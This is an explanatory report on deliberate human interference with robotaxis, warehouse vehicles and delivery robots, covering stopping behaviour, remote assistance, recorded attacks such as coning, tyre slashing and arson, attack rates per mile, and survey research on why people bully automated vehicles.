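# Malicious disruption of autonomous vehicles and robots

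## What counts as a disruption, and how does a driverless machine react to one?

Autonomous vehicles (AVs) are road vehicles that drive themselves without a human ready to take over. The most familiar are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers. Automated guided vehicles (AGVs), also driverless, carry goods around a site such as a warehouse, factory or port. Delivery robots take parcels and meals along the pavement. They move at roughly the pace of an AGV but, like robotaxis, share their space with strangers. People who get in the way of these machines usually do so by accident or because they are not paying attention. Some deliberately stand in front of a vehicle, damage it, deceive its sensors or break into its software.

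A disruption is any outside event that stops, delays, misleads or damages the machine, whether or not anyone intended it. A box that falls off a shelf into the aisle is a disruption, but a worn-out brake pump is a fault because the problem comes from inside the machine. Interference is a disruption that a person causes on purpose. An adversary is a person who interferes and adapts to how the machine reacts. A fallen box stays where it is while the vehicle steers round it, but an adversary can step sideways to block the vehicle again, which makes adversaries much harder to design for.

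### From sensing to braking

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists what a driverless vehicle must do for itself before it can be approved in the EU: steer, speed up and slow down, watch its surroundings, plan manoeuvres and signal to others. The list does not include choosing the destination.

Engineers usually arrange this work as a sequence of steps. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser light) collect readings. Perception software turns the readings into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "cyclist" or "van". The system then estimates where each object will go next, and planning software picks a path and a speed. Control software converts the plan into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. The cycle repeats many times a second.

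A disruption can enter at any link in the chain, and later links act on whatever input they receive. If glare adds a phantom object to the list of perceived objects, the planner will brake for it, which is the correct response to that input. A person who stands in front of the bumper stops the vehicle without causing an error at any link.

### Operating limits, stopping and remote help

Every current driverless machine is designed for a limited set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission requires a vehicle to recognise when it is about to leave its ODD, and lists conditions to monitor, including rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, type of road and geographical area. None of the listed conditions concerns how people behave, so a vehicle can meet a hostile crowd while all of them still hold.

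A vehicle that cannot safely continue has to reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable state, usually a stop, that lowers the chance of a crash. Under the EU rules, it should brake at no more than 4 m/s² if it can, stop in the "safest possible place" and signal what it is doing. It may set off again only after its self-checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause is gone. An ordinary wait behind a pedestrian is different because the car is still driving, even though it is stationary. The wait becomes a minimal risk condition if the obstruction lasts so long that the system abandons the trip.

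Many stuck vehicles then request remote assistance, in which staff at a distance advise the vehicle on how to proceed. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) describes assistants who answer questions from the car, do not watch it continuously, and give advice that the car's software may reject. The company had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The median one-way delay was 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 m in 250 milliseconds, before the assistant has seen the picture, so the car itself has to handle emergency braking.

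For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven US companies how often their remote assistants step in, and all seven refused to disclose it. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how a burst of simultaneous requests would affect a team of 70. Several of the companies said that a car that cannot reach an assistant in time will go to a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road. In 2023, however, some robotaxis blocked roads after losing their mobile connection. The companies also said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the senator's staff cited a federal accident investigation of a Waymo vehicle that illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from an assistant.

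Advice is different from remote driving, though the line between them varies. Tesla told the same office that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (Reuters, 2026) reported that some of Waymo's US staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, and that Waymo said this had never happened outside training. The EU rules let a remote operator request similarly slow movement, up to 6 km/h, while the automated system keeps driving.

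### The warehouse vehicle and its protective field

*Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (Howey, Schreiter and colleagues, 2026) reports that most industrial AGVs carry 1 to 8 tons at a top speed of 2 to 3 m/s. They share the floor with pedestrians and human-driven trucks. Older models follow fixed paths, while newer ones plan their own way around obstacles, which makes them more useful but less predictable to people nearby.

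These people rely mostly on a laser scanner for their safety. It sweeps a beam around in a flat plane and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Engineers define two zones in that plane. An object in the outer warning field makes the vehicle slow down, and an object in the inner protective field makes it stop. SICK (2021), in *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle*, explains that scanners let AGVs travel faster than they could with bump strips, which react only on contact. SICK makes such scanners, so it is not a neutral party, but its reasoning is sound.

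The slowing can be gradual. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) models a robot arm whose speed falls in a straight line between the two boundaries. If d is the distance to the nearest person, d₀ the edge of the protective field and d₁ the edge of the warning field, the arm moves at

v = v_nominal × (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

It runs at full speed when nobody is within d₁, at half speed when someone stands midway between the edges, and stops at d₀.

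The scanner does not classify what enters the field, so a worker and a rolling drum have the same effect. A road vehicle could not work this way because something is always close to it in traffic, so it has to judge which objects matter and where they are heading. The AGV's stop can also work independently of its route planning. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) separates two requirements for a factory AGV: it must not plan a path that ends in a collision, and it must stop before a collision even if it has planned such a path.

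Much of the remaining difference comes from control over the site. The final draft of ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the international safety standard for driverless trucks, has clauses on detecting people in the path, the emergency stop and preparing the operating zone. An earlier draft's scope included reasonably foreseeable misuse but excluded the additional hazards of public zones and public roads. A warehouse manager can train everyone on the floor and discipline those who interfere with the machines, but a robotaxi operator cannot train or discipline passers-by.

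### How much room a stop needs

Suppose a vehicle travels at speed v, and a delay t passes between the moment an obstacle appears and the moment the brakes take hold. In that time the vehicle covers v·t. The brakes then slow it at a constant rate a, so its speed reaches zero after v/a seconds. Its average speed over those seconds is v/2, and it covers v²/(2a). Adding the two parts gives the stopping distance:

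d = v·t + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 s and firm braking at 7 m/s², covers 6.9 m before the brakes act and 13.8 m afterwards, about 20.7 m in all. An AGV travelling at 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 s and gentle braking at 1 m/s², needs 0.45 m plus 1.13 m to stop, or about 1.6 m.

Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, the same AGV at 3 m/s would need 5.4 m. Mobile Industrial Robots' warehouse robots therefore switch to larger protective fields as they speed up, as the company explains in *Field switching and Personnel detection*. Softer braking also increases the stopping distance. At 4 m/s², the EU's target for a minimal risk stop, the car needs 31 m. For vehicles with standing passengers, EU rules normally cap acceleration and braking at 2.4 m/s², which increases the stopping distance to 47 m.

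The formula treats the obstacle as fixed, and people walk. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses a fuller version for a factory robot:

S = u·(t + T) + v·t + b + m

Here u is the speed of the person, v is the speed of the robot, t is the reaction time, T is the stopping time and b is the braking distance. The last term, m, combines a safety margin with allowances for errors in the measured position. The AGV above takes 1.8 s to react and brake. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018) cites a mean walking speed of 1.49 m/s at zebra crossings. Someone walking towards the AGV at that speed covers 2.7 m in that time, so the protective distance grows from 1.6 m to about 4.3 m before any margins. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) sets the minimum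 distance for the case where both parties approach at their maximum speeds.

SICK advises keeping the field as small as the stopping distance allows, because a larger one detects people and objects that were never in danger. A scanner normally has to detect an object on two sweeps in a row before it reacts. Requiring more sweeps prevents false stops from dust or welding sparks, but it also lengthens the delay t, which means the field has to be larger.

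### The range of disruptions

Most disruptions can be sorted by what the person intended and which part of the machine or its surroundings they could reach. The examples in the table are illustrative and don't describe actual incidents.

| Intent | The space around the machine | Its body | Its sensors | Its software and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | A pedestrian trips off the kerb | Another driver runs into it | Low sun dazzles a camera | A mobile network fails and cuts off remote staff |
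| Carelessness | A van driver double-parks across the lane | A passenger leaves a door open | A worker leaves loose wrapping over a scanner | A technician loads an outdated site map |
| Testing the machine | Someone steps out to see whether it brakes | Children push a delivery robot to see what it does | A bystander waves at a camera to get a reaction | A hobbyist probes the operator's app |
| Protest or gain | A group stands in the road to halt the service | A thief opens the cargo compartment | A protester covers a sensor | An extortionist locks the operator out of its fleet system |
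| Intent to harm | Someone boxes in a car to reach its passenger | Someone smashes or burns it | An attacker feeds in false signals so that it misses an obstacle | An intruder sends it a dangerous command |

Only the lower three rows count as interference. From each to the next, the person has less need to be at the scene. Someone obstructing a vehicle has to be there or leave something there, while an intruder in its software may be in another country and may reach many vehicles at once.

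The table leaves out what the adversary knows. It puts a passer-by with a grudge in the same row as a former maintenance worker with the same grudge, although the former worker is much more dangerous. Engineers who plan for adversaries write a threat model, which states what the adversary wants, knows and can reach.

The rows also overlap. A pedestrian who steps in front of a car may have stumbled, or may be looking at a phone, testing whether the car will brake, protesting, or planning to rob the passenger, so the same act can fall under any of the five rows in the first column. For about the first second, the motive makes no difference. If the person appears 15 m ahead of the car in the worked example, the car travels 6.9 m before it brakes and hits them at about 32 km/h.

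A person's motive for blocking a car starts to matter once the car has stopped. Someone distracted by a phone will soon move on, so the car is right to wait. Waiting won't clear the road of a protester who intends to stay, and it helps a robber. Rasouli and Tsotsos predicted that people would step in front of autonomous vehicles to make them change route or to interrupt their operation, and argued that understanding a person's intention would help the vehicle respond. But sensors measure position and movement, so the vehicle has to estimate intent from what the person does over the next few seconds, and intent can change in that time. For example, someone who crossed without looking may notice that the car stopped and step out again for fun.

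### Safety, availability and property

A disruption can harm safety (people get hurt), availability (the machine can't do its job) or property (the vehicle, its load or whatever stands nearby). A van blocking a loading bay affects only availability. A broken window is property damage, and it usually reduces availability too, since the vehicle has to go in for repair.

Stopping is the standard response because it is a simple way to protect people. A stationary machine cannot run anyone over, and a machine can stop without working out what is in front of it. The European Commission says vehicles should avoid disrupting traffic, but it gives the highest priority to protecting human life.

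Stopping in this way makes a machine less available for work. In the *MiR250 User Guide* (2020), Mobile Industrial Robots warned customers that in busy areas the robot will stop and reassess its path many times a day, "wasting valuable time", and suggested routing it elsewhere. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* reports that stops for people near the robot added 11% to total production time, compared with running without any interventions. Those stops happened in a factory, where workers have every reason to keep the line moving. In public, anyone who wants to hold up a machine can do so by presenting it with something it stops for. The extreme case is the freezing robot problem, in which a robot that yields to everyone makes little or no progress among people.

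The rules for restarting can increase the time lost to a disruption. A Mobile Industrial Robots vehicle restarts automatically once its protective field has been clear for at least two seconds. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) requires a person to acknowledge every stop first, so a one-second intrusion halts the machine until somebody responds. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires a self-parking car to go straight to a minimal risk condition when it recognises misuse or damage. This is a sensible precaution against injury, but it also lets people stop the car by deliberately misusing it. Stopping protects property by preventing collisions with shelving and parked cars, but a stationary vehicle is easier to climb on, open or break.

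Stopping can itself be unsafe, most obviously in the wrong place. SAE International, the engineering body whose definitions the industry uses, ties the minimal risk condition to what a particular system can achieve under the circumstances. A 2022 commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society objected that a system that can only stop in its own lane would then always succeed. It proposed two terms instead: the attainable condition, which is the best that the particular system can achieve, and the expected condition, which is the best that a working system could achieve given the road and the rest of the vehicle. Suppose a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, and the car stops in a live lane because it can no longer check the way to the shoulder. It has reached the attainable condition but not the expected one, so the driving system has failed even if it could have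 done no better.

This distinction applies well to deliberate interference. When a crowd blocks the way to the shoulder, stopping in the lane is the expected condition, because no system could do better. But if the car stops in the lane because someone has covered a sensor and it can't see clearly, the system has fallen short, and its designers should ask whether it needed a backup.

Regulators have not settled these questions. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), reported that the first global regulations for fully driverless vehicles were approved in June. One part, draft Regulation 185, will count as adopted six months after the United Nations (2026) issued its notice on 30 July, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. In April, while the reporting rules were under discussion, SAE noted in *ADS* (2026) that the text did not require a report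 when a vehicle reached its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place, and did not define such a place. Under a rule like that, stops in unsafe places, which matter most here, could go uncounted.

Stopping abruptly is also risky. Rasouli and Tsotsos recount the case of a very hesitant driver who had four accidents in four years. She was not legally at fault in any of them, and in three, another vehicle hit her from behind. Moving again after a stop can be worse. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, misclassified the collision, and dragged the person about 6 m while pulling over.

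Even cutting the power is dangerous for some machines. Brakes can hold a wheeled AGV in place without power, but a humanoid robot falls over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore defines the safe state as a balanced standstill, which requires the robot to keep its motors working.

When someone outside the vehicle threatens a passenger, stopping keeps the two of them together. The EU rules require a driverless vehicle to let its occupants request a stop and, in an emergency, to unlock automatic doors when it is safe to do so. These requirements suit a fire on board, but with an attacker at the door, judging whether unlocking is safe depends on recognising what the person outside wants.

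## What have people done to driverless vehicles and robots?

Most publicly recorded interference has involved Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States. People have blocked its cars, thrown eggs and rocks at them, slashed their tyres, smashed their windows and set them on fire, destroying some of them.

### Blocking and coning

In July 2023 Safe Street Rebel, an activist group in San Francisco, encouraged residents to stop robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that the campaign, called the "Week of Cone", came just before a state commission was due to decide whether Waymo and Cruise could run driverless taxis in the city around the clock. The group told its followers to choose empty cars. It complained that robotaxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles. The city's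 fire chief said her crews had logged 66 incidents with the cars since May 2022, including some in which a car ran over a hose or blocked a fire engine.

Nobody published a similar count of conings. A Cruise spokesperson told Taylor that the cones had had little impact on the fleet. The company had a reason to say so three days before the vote. But the claim is plausible, because one cone stops one car and Waymo alone had about 200 cars in the city. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know how many cars people had coned and how long each stood still.

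Police in Denver believe that one man is behind a much longer campaign. Waymo began carrying passengers there in September 2026 and had counted at least 30 attacks by late November. According to a police report obtained by the *Denver Post* and quoted in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026), the man pulls up in front of a robotaxi, puts cones around it to keep it in place, and throws eggs at it, sometimes without leaving his seat. The robotaxis' cameras recorded him and his car. Police traced the car to a company that leases vehicles to ride-hailing drivers but had not identified him by early December, according to *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf).

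Waymo puts the cost at about $2,000, though accounts differ on what that covers. Tangermann reports it as the total cost of the incidents. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) describes it as spending on cleaning, and Stumpf reports "up to" $2,000 to clean the cars. If it is the total for 30 eggings, each one cost about $67. None of the three accounts estimates the fares Waymo lost while the cars were out of service.

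The district attorney's office doubted that the man had committed a crime, because the eggs had done no damage, and it regarded the case as a civil matter. Waymo said it had suffered damage because it had to withdraw the cars and pay for cleaning. The office is still collecting evidence of possible damage and consulting the city attorney about legal ways to make the man stop. Its stated reason for doubting that there was a crime deals only with the eggs. A test based on damage would also miss the boxing in of cars, which is the part of the attack that stops the service, because it leaves no damage either.

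In Austin, police moved away a group of people who had been obstructing a Waymo car, Motor1 reported. A woman at the scene said that a man had grabbed her phone and hurt her finger, and that the officers did not take it seriously.

### Assaults, slashed tyres and broken windows

Waymo tested its vans around Phoenix for years before most other cities saw a driverless car. Phoenix New Times' *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle* reported that police in the suburb of Chandler had recorded more than 20 incidents in 2017 and 2018. People threw rocks at the vans, punctured a tyre and swerved towards them, and one person pointed a gun. All the vans had a backup driver at the wheel, so these were attacks on people as well as machines. The newspaper expected more trouble once the vans were empty.

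According to Voice Media Group, the newspaper's publisher, one man in that record harassed a Waymo van in Tempe in June 2018 and two more in Chandler a week later, where he made faces at them and swerved between lanes without regard for other traffic. Waymo showed the Chandler police its video of the second incident but would not give them a copy, and it did not usually help with prosecutions. The Truth About Cars' *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (2021) described several people who egged the vans in 2020, including one who followed the vans around all day to hit more than one.

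By 2024 Waymo had become more willing to go to court. That June, prosecutors in San Francisco charged one person with 17 counts of vandalism for slashing robotaxi tyres over three days. Cameras on the cars had recorded every instance, according to *San Francisco person accused of slashing tires of robotaxis*, an NBC News report copied by the site latestnewstodays. Some of the cars were carrying riders, but Waymo reported no injuries. The accused pleaded not guilty. The Independent reported that Waymo had also filed civil lawsuits over attacks on its cars.

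The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) announced a second case, with three counts of vandalism above $400 and one below that sum by someone with earlier convictions. The charges depend on the repair cost, which is easy to establish for a slashed tyre, whereas the car in the Denver case only needed washing.

Some people have attacked driverless cars with passengers inside. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue built from news reports, lists a May 2026 incident in which vandals in San Francisco smashed a Waymo car at a traffic light with a rider trapped inside. *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (Mathews, 2025) reports that a few years earlier a man with a hatchet chased several Cruise cars around the same city, sometimes while they carried passengers.

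### Arson

On 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded a Waymo car, broke its windows and threw a firework inside. The car burned out. Firefighters had heard that about ten people took part, and a video shows others cheering (Mollman, 2024, *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*). The car had no riders, and Waymo knew of no injuries. Mollman could not tell whether the crowd disliked robotaxis or had got carried away.

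In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against federal immigration raids, people damaged at least six Waymo cars, some of which burned completely. Waymo told Mathews that passengers had got out before the vandalism began and that no rider or employee was hurt. The company then pulled its cars out of the downtown area but kept operating elsewhere in the city. Some protesters also attacked Lime electric scooters, and Mathews found it unclear whether people had targeted the driverless cars specifically or attacked them only because they were nearby.

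Analysts quoted by Mathews put the price of each car at $150,000 to $200,000, so one burned car costs at least 75 times the total reported cleaning bill in Denver. Burning one also endangers people nearby. The Los Angeles police warned the public to stay away because burning lithium-ion batteries release toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride.

### Robots on pavements and in workplaces

The best-known attack on a robot was the destruction of hitchBOT, a talking figure that could not move by itself. Canadian researchers built it to find out whether strangers would give a robot a lift. Drivers carried it across Canada in 2014. In 2015, about two weeks into its trip across the United States, somebody in Philadelphia tore off its head and limbs. hitchBOT had not delayed anyone and could not have taken anyone's job, so at least some people will attack a robot that is no obstacle to them.

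Security robots are different because their job is to watch people. Knightscope, a Californian company, makes the K5, a wheeled robot with cameras that patrols car parks and pavements. In April 2017 police in Silicon Valley said that a drunk man had attacked one. Later that year an animal charity in San Francisco used a K5 to patrol the streets around its building, where homeless people were camping. Some of the campers complained that the robot harassed them, and people reportedly threw a tarpaulin over it, knocked it down and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. The charity took it off the streets in December, partly because of the complaints and interference. By contrast, the burning of a car has not led Waymo to end its service in any city.

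People can steal delivery robots as well as damage them, because the robots are light enough to lift. Starship Technologies, which runs delivery robots in several countries, fitted them with an alarm that screeches loudly when somebody picks one up, and local press in the English town of Milton Keynes credited the noise with putting off thieves in 2020. The alarm shows that the company expected trouble, but not how often it happens. Delivery companies have published little data for comparing the number of attacks with the number of trips. The evidence on children is better, because researchers have watched them block, kick and punch robots in public places, even when the robot asked them to stop.

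There is hardly any public record of people deliberately interfering with AGVs in warehouses and factories, but it may still happen. The draft international standard for driverless trucks covered reasonably foreseeable misuse, so its drafters expected some. These sites are private property, and a manager who catches a worker holding up a vehicle has no reason to tell anyone outside the company. The vehicle's log is of limited help because it records the same stop whether a worker steps into the protective field to annoy a supervisor or to take a short cut.

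### Setting the attacks against the miles

Counts of attacks mean little without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. The table lists the attacks described above that fall within that total and have a reported number. The vandalism figures are counts of accusations. The table omits the Arizona incidents of 2017–18 because those vans had backup drivers.

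| Episode | Number of acts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, February 2024 | 1 car burned | Mollman |
| San Francisco, June 2024 | 17 counts of tyre slashing | NBC News report |
| Los Angeles, June 2025 | At least 6 cars damaged or burned | Mathews |
| San Francisco, June 2025 | 1 car vandalised | Mathews |
| San Francisco, charges of August 2025 | 4 counts of vandalism | San Francisco District Attorney |
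| San Francisco, May 2026 | 1 car smashed with a rider inside | AI Incident Database |

These add up to 30 acts, or one for every 9 million miles. The true number is at least 30 and probably much higher. For example, this count leaves out every coning because nobody counted them.

The result is also less precise than 30 events would normally allow, because the acts came in clusters. One person is accused of 17 of them, and six happened during one weekend of protest. Waymo calculates the error bars on its crash rates with a Poisson model, which treats events as independent. Under that model, the 95% interval for 30 acts runs from one per 6 million to one per 13 million miles. If the acts are instead treated as six independent episodes, averaging five acts each, the interval widens to between one per 4 million and one per 25 million miles. Even that interval is too narrow, since the episodes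 differ so much in size.

Denver shows how much one person can change the total. The 30 or more attacks there doubled the count in under three months, while the fleet's mileage grew by about a third over the whole period since June, based on the 4 million miles a week that Stumpf reports. Waymo's mileage figures stop before the Denver service began, so nobody outside the company can work out a local rate. The attacks look rare when averaged over the national fleet, but staff running a small new service in one city will have had to deal with one every few days.

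The differences between cities may also be misleading. San Francisco accounts for 24 of the 30 acts in the table, with 82.4 million driverless miles in the Bay Area, and Los Angeles accounts for the other six, with 67.1 million miles. Phoenix has more miles than either, at 92.1 million, but no acts in the table, even though people there threw eggs and ice cream at the vans in 2020. San Franciscans may well be more hostile, but their city also has more reporters covering robotaxis, and prosecutors who issue press releases about them. The data in the table aren't enough to separate these explanations.

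Trends over time have the same weakness. Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco rose nearly 200-fold, from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. Reports of attacks could have multiplied over those years even as each car became less likely to be attacked. Even this rough check is impossible for most other operators, because they publish little or no mileage data and no national rule requires them to.

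Miles may also be the wrong unit. They suit crashes, which mostly happen while a car is moving, but a vandal can slash the tyres of a car waiting for its next passenger, and a crowd is most dangerous to a car that has stopped. Hours spent in public places, ideally broken down by district and time of day, would be a better measure of exposure, but operators do not publish those figures.

### What the official records leave out

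Police records depend on people reporting attacks. Waymo counted at least 30 attacks in Denver, Slashdot notes, but its investigator reported only seven to the police, even though the company had video of the suspect and wanted him to stop. The number of court cases also depends on company policy. Waymo gave prosecutors little help in Arizona in 2018 but was suing people in San Francisco by 2024, so a rise in court cases between those years could reflect its choices as much as the public's behaviour.

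Journalists favour incidents that look dramatic on video. Several articles about one event may also be based on the same few statements. The accounts of the Denver case all draw on one police report and on comments from Waymo and the prosecutors, so having several of them adds little evidence. The AI Incident Database lists only one news report for the attack of May 2026, in which a rider feared for their life. The public might never have heard of that attack if the rider had not spoken to a journalist.

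The main official source in the United States is the crash data that companies must send to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Waymo says they must report any physical contact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. Someone who stands in front of a car makes no contact with it, and a cone placed gently on a bonnet does no damage, so neither has to be reported. Whether a thrown egg counts is open to the same dispute as in Denver. A smashed window could qualify, but it would be listed among ordinary crashes. NHTSA sorts crashes by the type of automation that was engaged. Waymo sorts its own into 11 types, such as head-on, cyclist and single-vehicle, but has none for deliberate acts. A researcher looking for deliberate acts would have to read the written narratives and guess what people intended.

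An earlier Waymo study, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), has a separate category for cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist hits the vehicle. The category contains three events, one real and two simulated, and in each the person touched the side of a van that had already stopped. It is based on who moved into whom, regardless of intent, so it would include both a cyclist who wobbles into a van and a passer-by who punches one.

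California's crash reports used to record some interference with driverless cars. By early March 2018, two of the six reports filed in the state that year involved people who had slapped or shouted at driverless cars. All the cars were being tested at the time. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found that companies still have to report only crashes that happen during testing, while Waymo says most of its driving in California is now commercial. The state's record therefore shrank as the service grew. The Frisc reported in early 2026 that the regulator was rewriting the rules to cover all companies and all their driving, and to require reports of sudden braking for objects that do not exist. The Frisc mentioned no plan to record obstruction by people.

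Existing reports are hard to interpret. In one from July 2024, a cyclist stopped beside a stationary Waymo car, "reached out a hand and made contact" with it, dropped the bicycle and fell over. Waymo filed the report because the media had alleged a crash and the cyclist had reported an injury. The wording could describe someone steadying themselves, slapping the car or trying to stage an accident.

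Cities mainly record disruption caused by driverless vehicles rather than disruption done to them. In San Francisco's 66 fire department incidents, robotaxis got in the way of firefighters. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page links to a public log that staff update weekly with reports from other city departments and calls to the city's helpline. Residents call the helpline when a stranded car blocks their street, but someone who stranded the car on purpose has no reason to call, and the car's passenger is more likely to complain to the company.

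All of these records therefore miss minor obstruction, which usually lasts a few minutes, leaves nothing to repair and ends when the person walks away. The operators could count it, since their cars log every stop and film the surroundings, and a car that stays blocked will often call a remote assistant. But the operators would not tell a senator how often those assistants step in, and a count of blocked cars would have to come from much the same logs, so they are unlikely to publish one.

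## Who interferes, and why?

Police reports and company logs usually record what happened to a car but not why. To learn about motives, researchers have filmed encounters with cars that only look driverless, surveyed drivers, interviewed children who had just attacked a robot, and read the comments that residents sent to a regulator. None of these studies looked specifically at people who had slashed tyres or burned cars, so the evidence about motives is better for mild interference than for the worst attacks.

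### Curiosity and amusement

In *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020), Moore, Currano and colleagues fitted ordinary cars with fake lidar and "Driverless Vehicle" stickers. The driver, disguised as a car seat, kept full control. In five studies over four years in three countries, the researchers saw ten cases of what they call griefing, a term from online gaming for harassing other players by using the game in ways its makers did not intend. They preferred it to "bullying" because some of the people they filmed were not trying to be violent or demeaning. The behaviour ranged from playful to aggressive, but they pointed out that even a playful act is a problem for an operator if it delays the car.

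*Ghost driver*, which describes the method, reports that more than 80% of participants in early trials of the disguise believed the car was driving itself. The ten cases show that members of the public will harass such a car without prompting from researchers, but they don't show how often this happens.

Moore and colleagues also proposed design principles for countering griefing, which they called "speculative" and offered to start a discussion. They argued for acting now because nobody knows how long the behaviour will take to fade, and cars have to cope with it in the meantime.

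Children have given the most direct account of interfering for fun. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues watched the robot Robovie II travel around a shopping mall in Osaka, where children surrounded it so that it couldn't leave, covered its sensors, called it names and kicked it. Over 13 days the researchers obtained 23 usable interviews with children aged five to nine who had seriously abused the robot. Elektor's *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children* reports that 35% (eight children) said they did it for enjoyment, 22% (five) out of curiosity and 17% (four) because others were doing it. The sample is small, and young children may struggle to explain their motives to an adult. Even so, the answers suggest that a robot's reaction can be part of the attraction, in which case visible reactions to abuse would make it more enjoyable.

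### Saving time

Drivers have a practical reason to push in front of an AV, since they expect it to give way. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, surveyed 998 drivers, 495 in China and 503 in South Korea. Each read eleven traffic scenarios and rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they were to respond with a particular aggressive act. In one, a slow car is ahead in the middle lane and the driver could overtake it on the wrong side. Overall, drivers who were asked to imagine that the other car was an AV reported a greater intention to behave aggressively than those who were asked to imagine a human driving it.

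Liu and colleagues call all eleven acts bullying, which they define as improper or violent behaviour intended to damage or obstruct other vehicles. But someone who overtakes on the wrong side mostly wants to get past, so a high score on the scale can come from impatience without any wish to hold up the AV.

Hostility to the technology explains very little of the aggression. Liu (2022), in *Social interactions between human and machine drivers*, reported a correlation of −0.087 between drivers' attitudes to AVs and their intention to bully them, which means the two share less than 1% of their variation. The share was nearly 3% among the Chinese drivers, and there was no significant link among the South Koreans. A campaign to make AVs more popular would probably do little to stop drivers from bullying them.

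Wang, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Analysis of bullying behavior by human-driven vehicles toward automated vehicles*, looked for other causes. In November 2023 they surveyed 407 drivers in Changsha, China, about a situation in which the driver approaches an unsignalled junction at 40 km/h while an AV approaches from the right. Chinese law gives priority to the vehicle on the right, so the researchers counted going first as bullying. They then fitted a structural equation model, which infers beliefs and attitudes from groups of survey answers, to estimate how strongly each belief or attitude predicted the intention to go first.

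| Predictor | What it measured | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Whether the driver would go first at a passenger's request, or despite a passenger's objection | 0.660 |
| Sense of control | Whether the driver trusted the AV to avoid a crash, and could cope if it did not give way | 0.162 |
| Attitude | Fear of colliding with the AV | −0.120 |
| Message from the AV | Whether the AV sent the driver a request to go first | −0.253 |
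| Experience | More than six years of driving | 0.162 |
| Age | Over 40, compared with 18 to 30 | −0.139 |

A positive coefficient means that the intention to go first rises with the predictor, and a larger number means a stronger link. The survey can't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that social norms, rather than emotion, drive people to bully AVs. Both questions about norms were about whether the driver would go first, which is almost the same as the intention itself, so the answers were bound to correlate strongly with it. The survey measured no emotion except fear, so it could not have detected anger.

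The result for sense of control is weaker but easier to believe. Of the drivers, 28.8% trusted the AV to take evasive action if they went first, and those who felt more in control were more willing to go first. This fits the idea that people take priority from an AV because they think it is safe. But Wang and colleagues had no comparison group facing a human-driven car, so some of these drivers may push in front of human drivers too.

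The two surveys only partly agree on who is most likely to be aggressive. Liu and colleagues found greater intention among men, younger drivers and the Chinese participants. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes. They found less intention among drivers over 40, but only about 20 people in their sample were that old, while 79% were 30 or younger. Average intention was highest among those aged 31 to 40 (2.76 out of 5), followed by the youngest group (2.57) and the oldest (2.40), but the margins of error overlap.

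It is also unclear which age group the AV's message affects most. Wang and colleagues name older drivers as one of the groups on whom it works best, but their coefficients show the largest effect among the youngest drivers (−0.358) and the smallest among those over 40 (−0.250). In every age group, the message reduced drivers' stated intention to go first.

### Low regard for machines

People may also mistreat machines more readily because they think machines matter less. Liu, Zhai and Li (2022), in *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, showed 956 people a video filmed from inside a car as the car in front repeatedly braked hard. Some were told that the car with the camera had a human driver, and others that it was an AV. Those asked to judge the front car's behaviour "toward the AV" found it more acceptable, less risky, less upsetting and less immoral than those asked about its behaviour towards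 the human driver. When the question mentioned only the front car's behaviour, the two groups gave similar answers.

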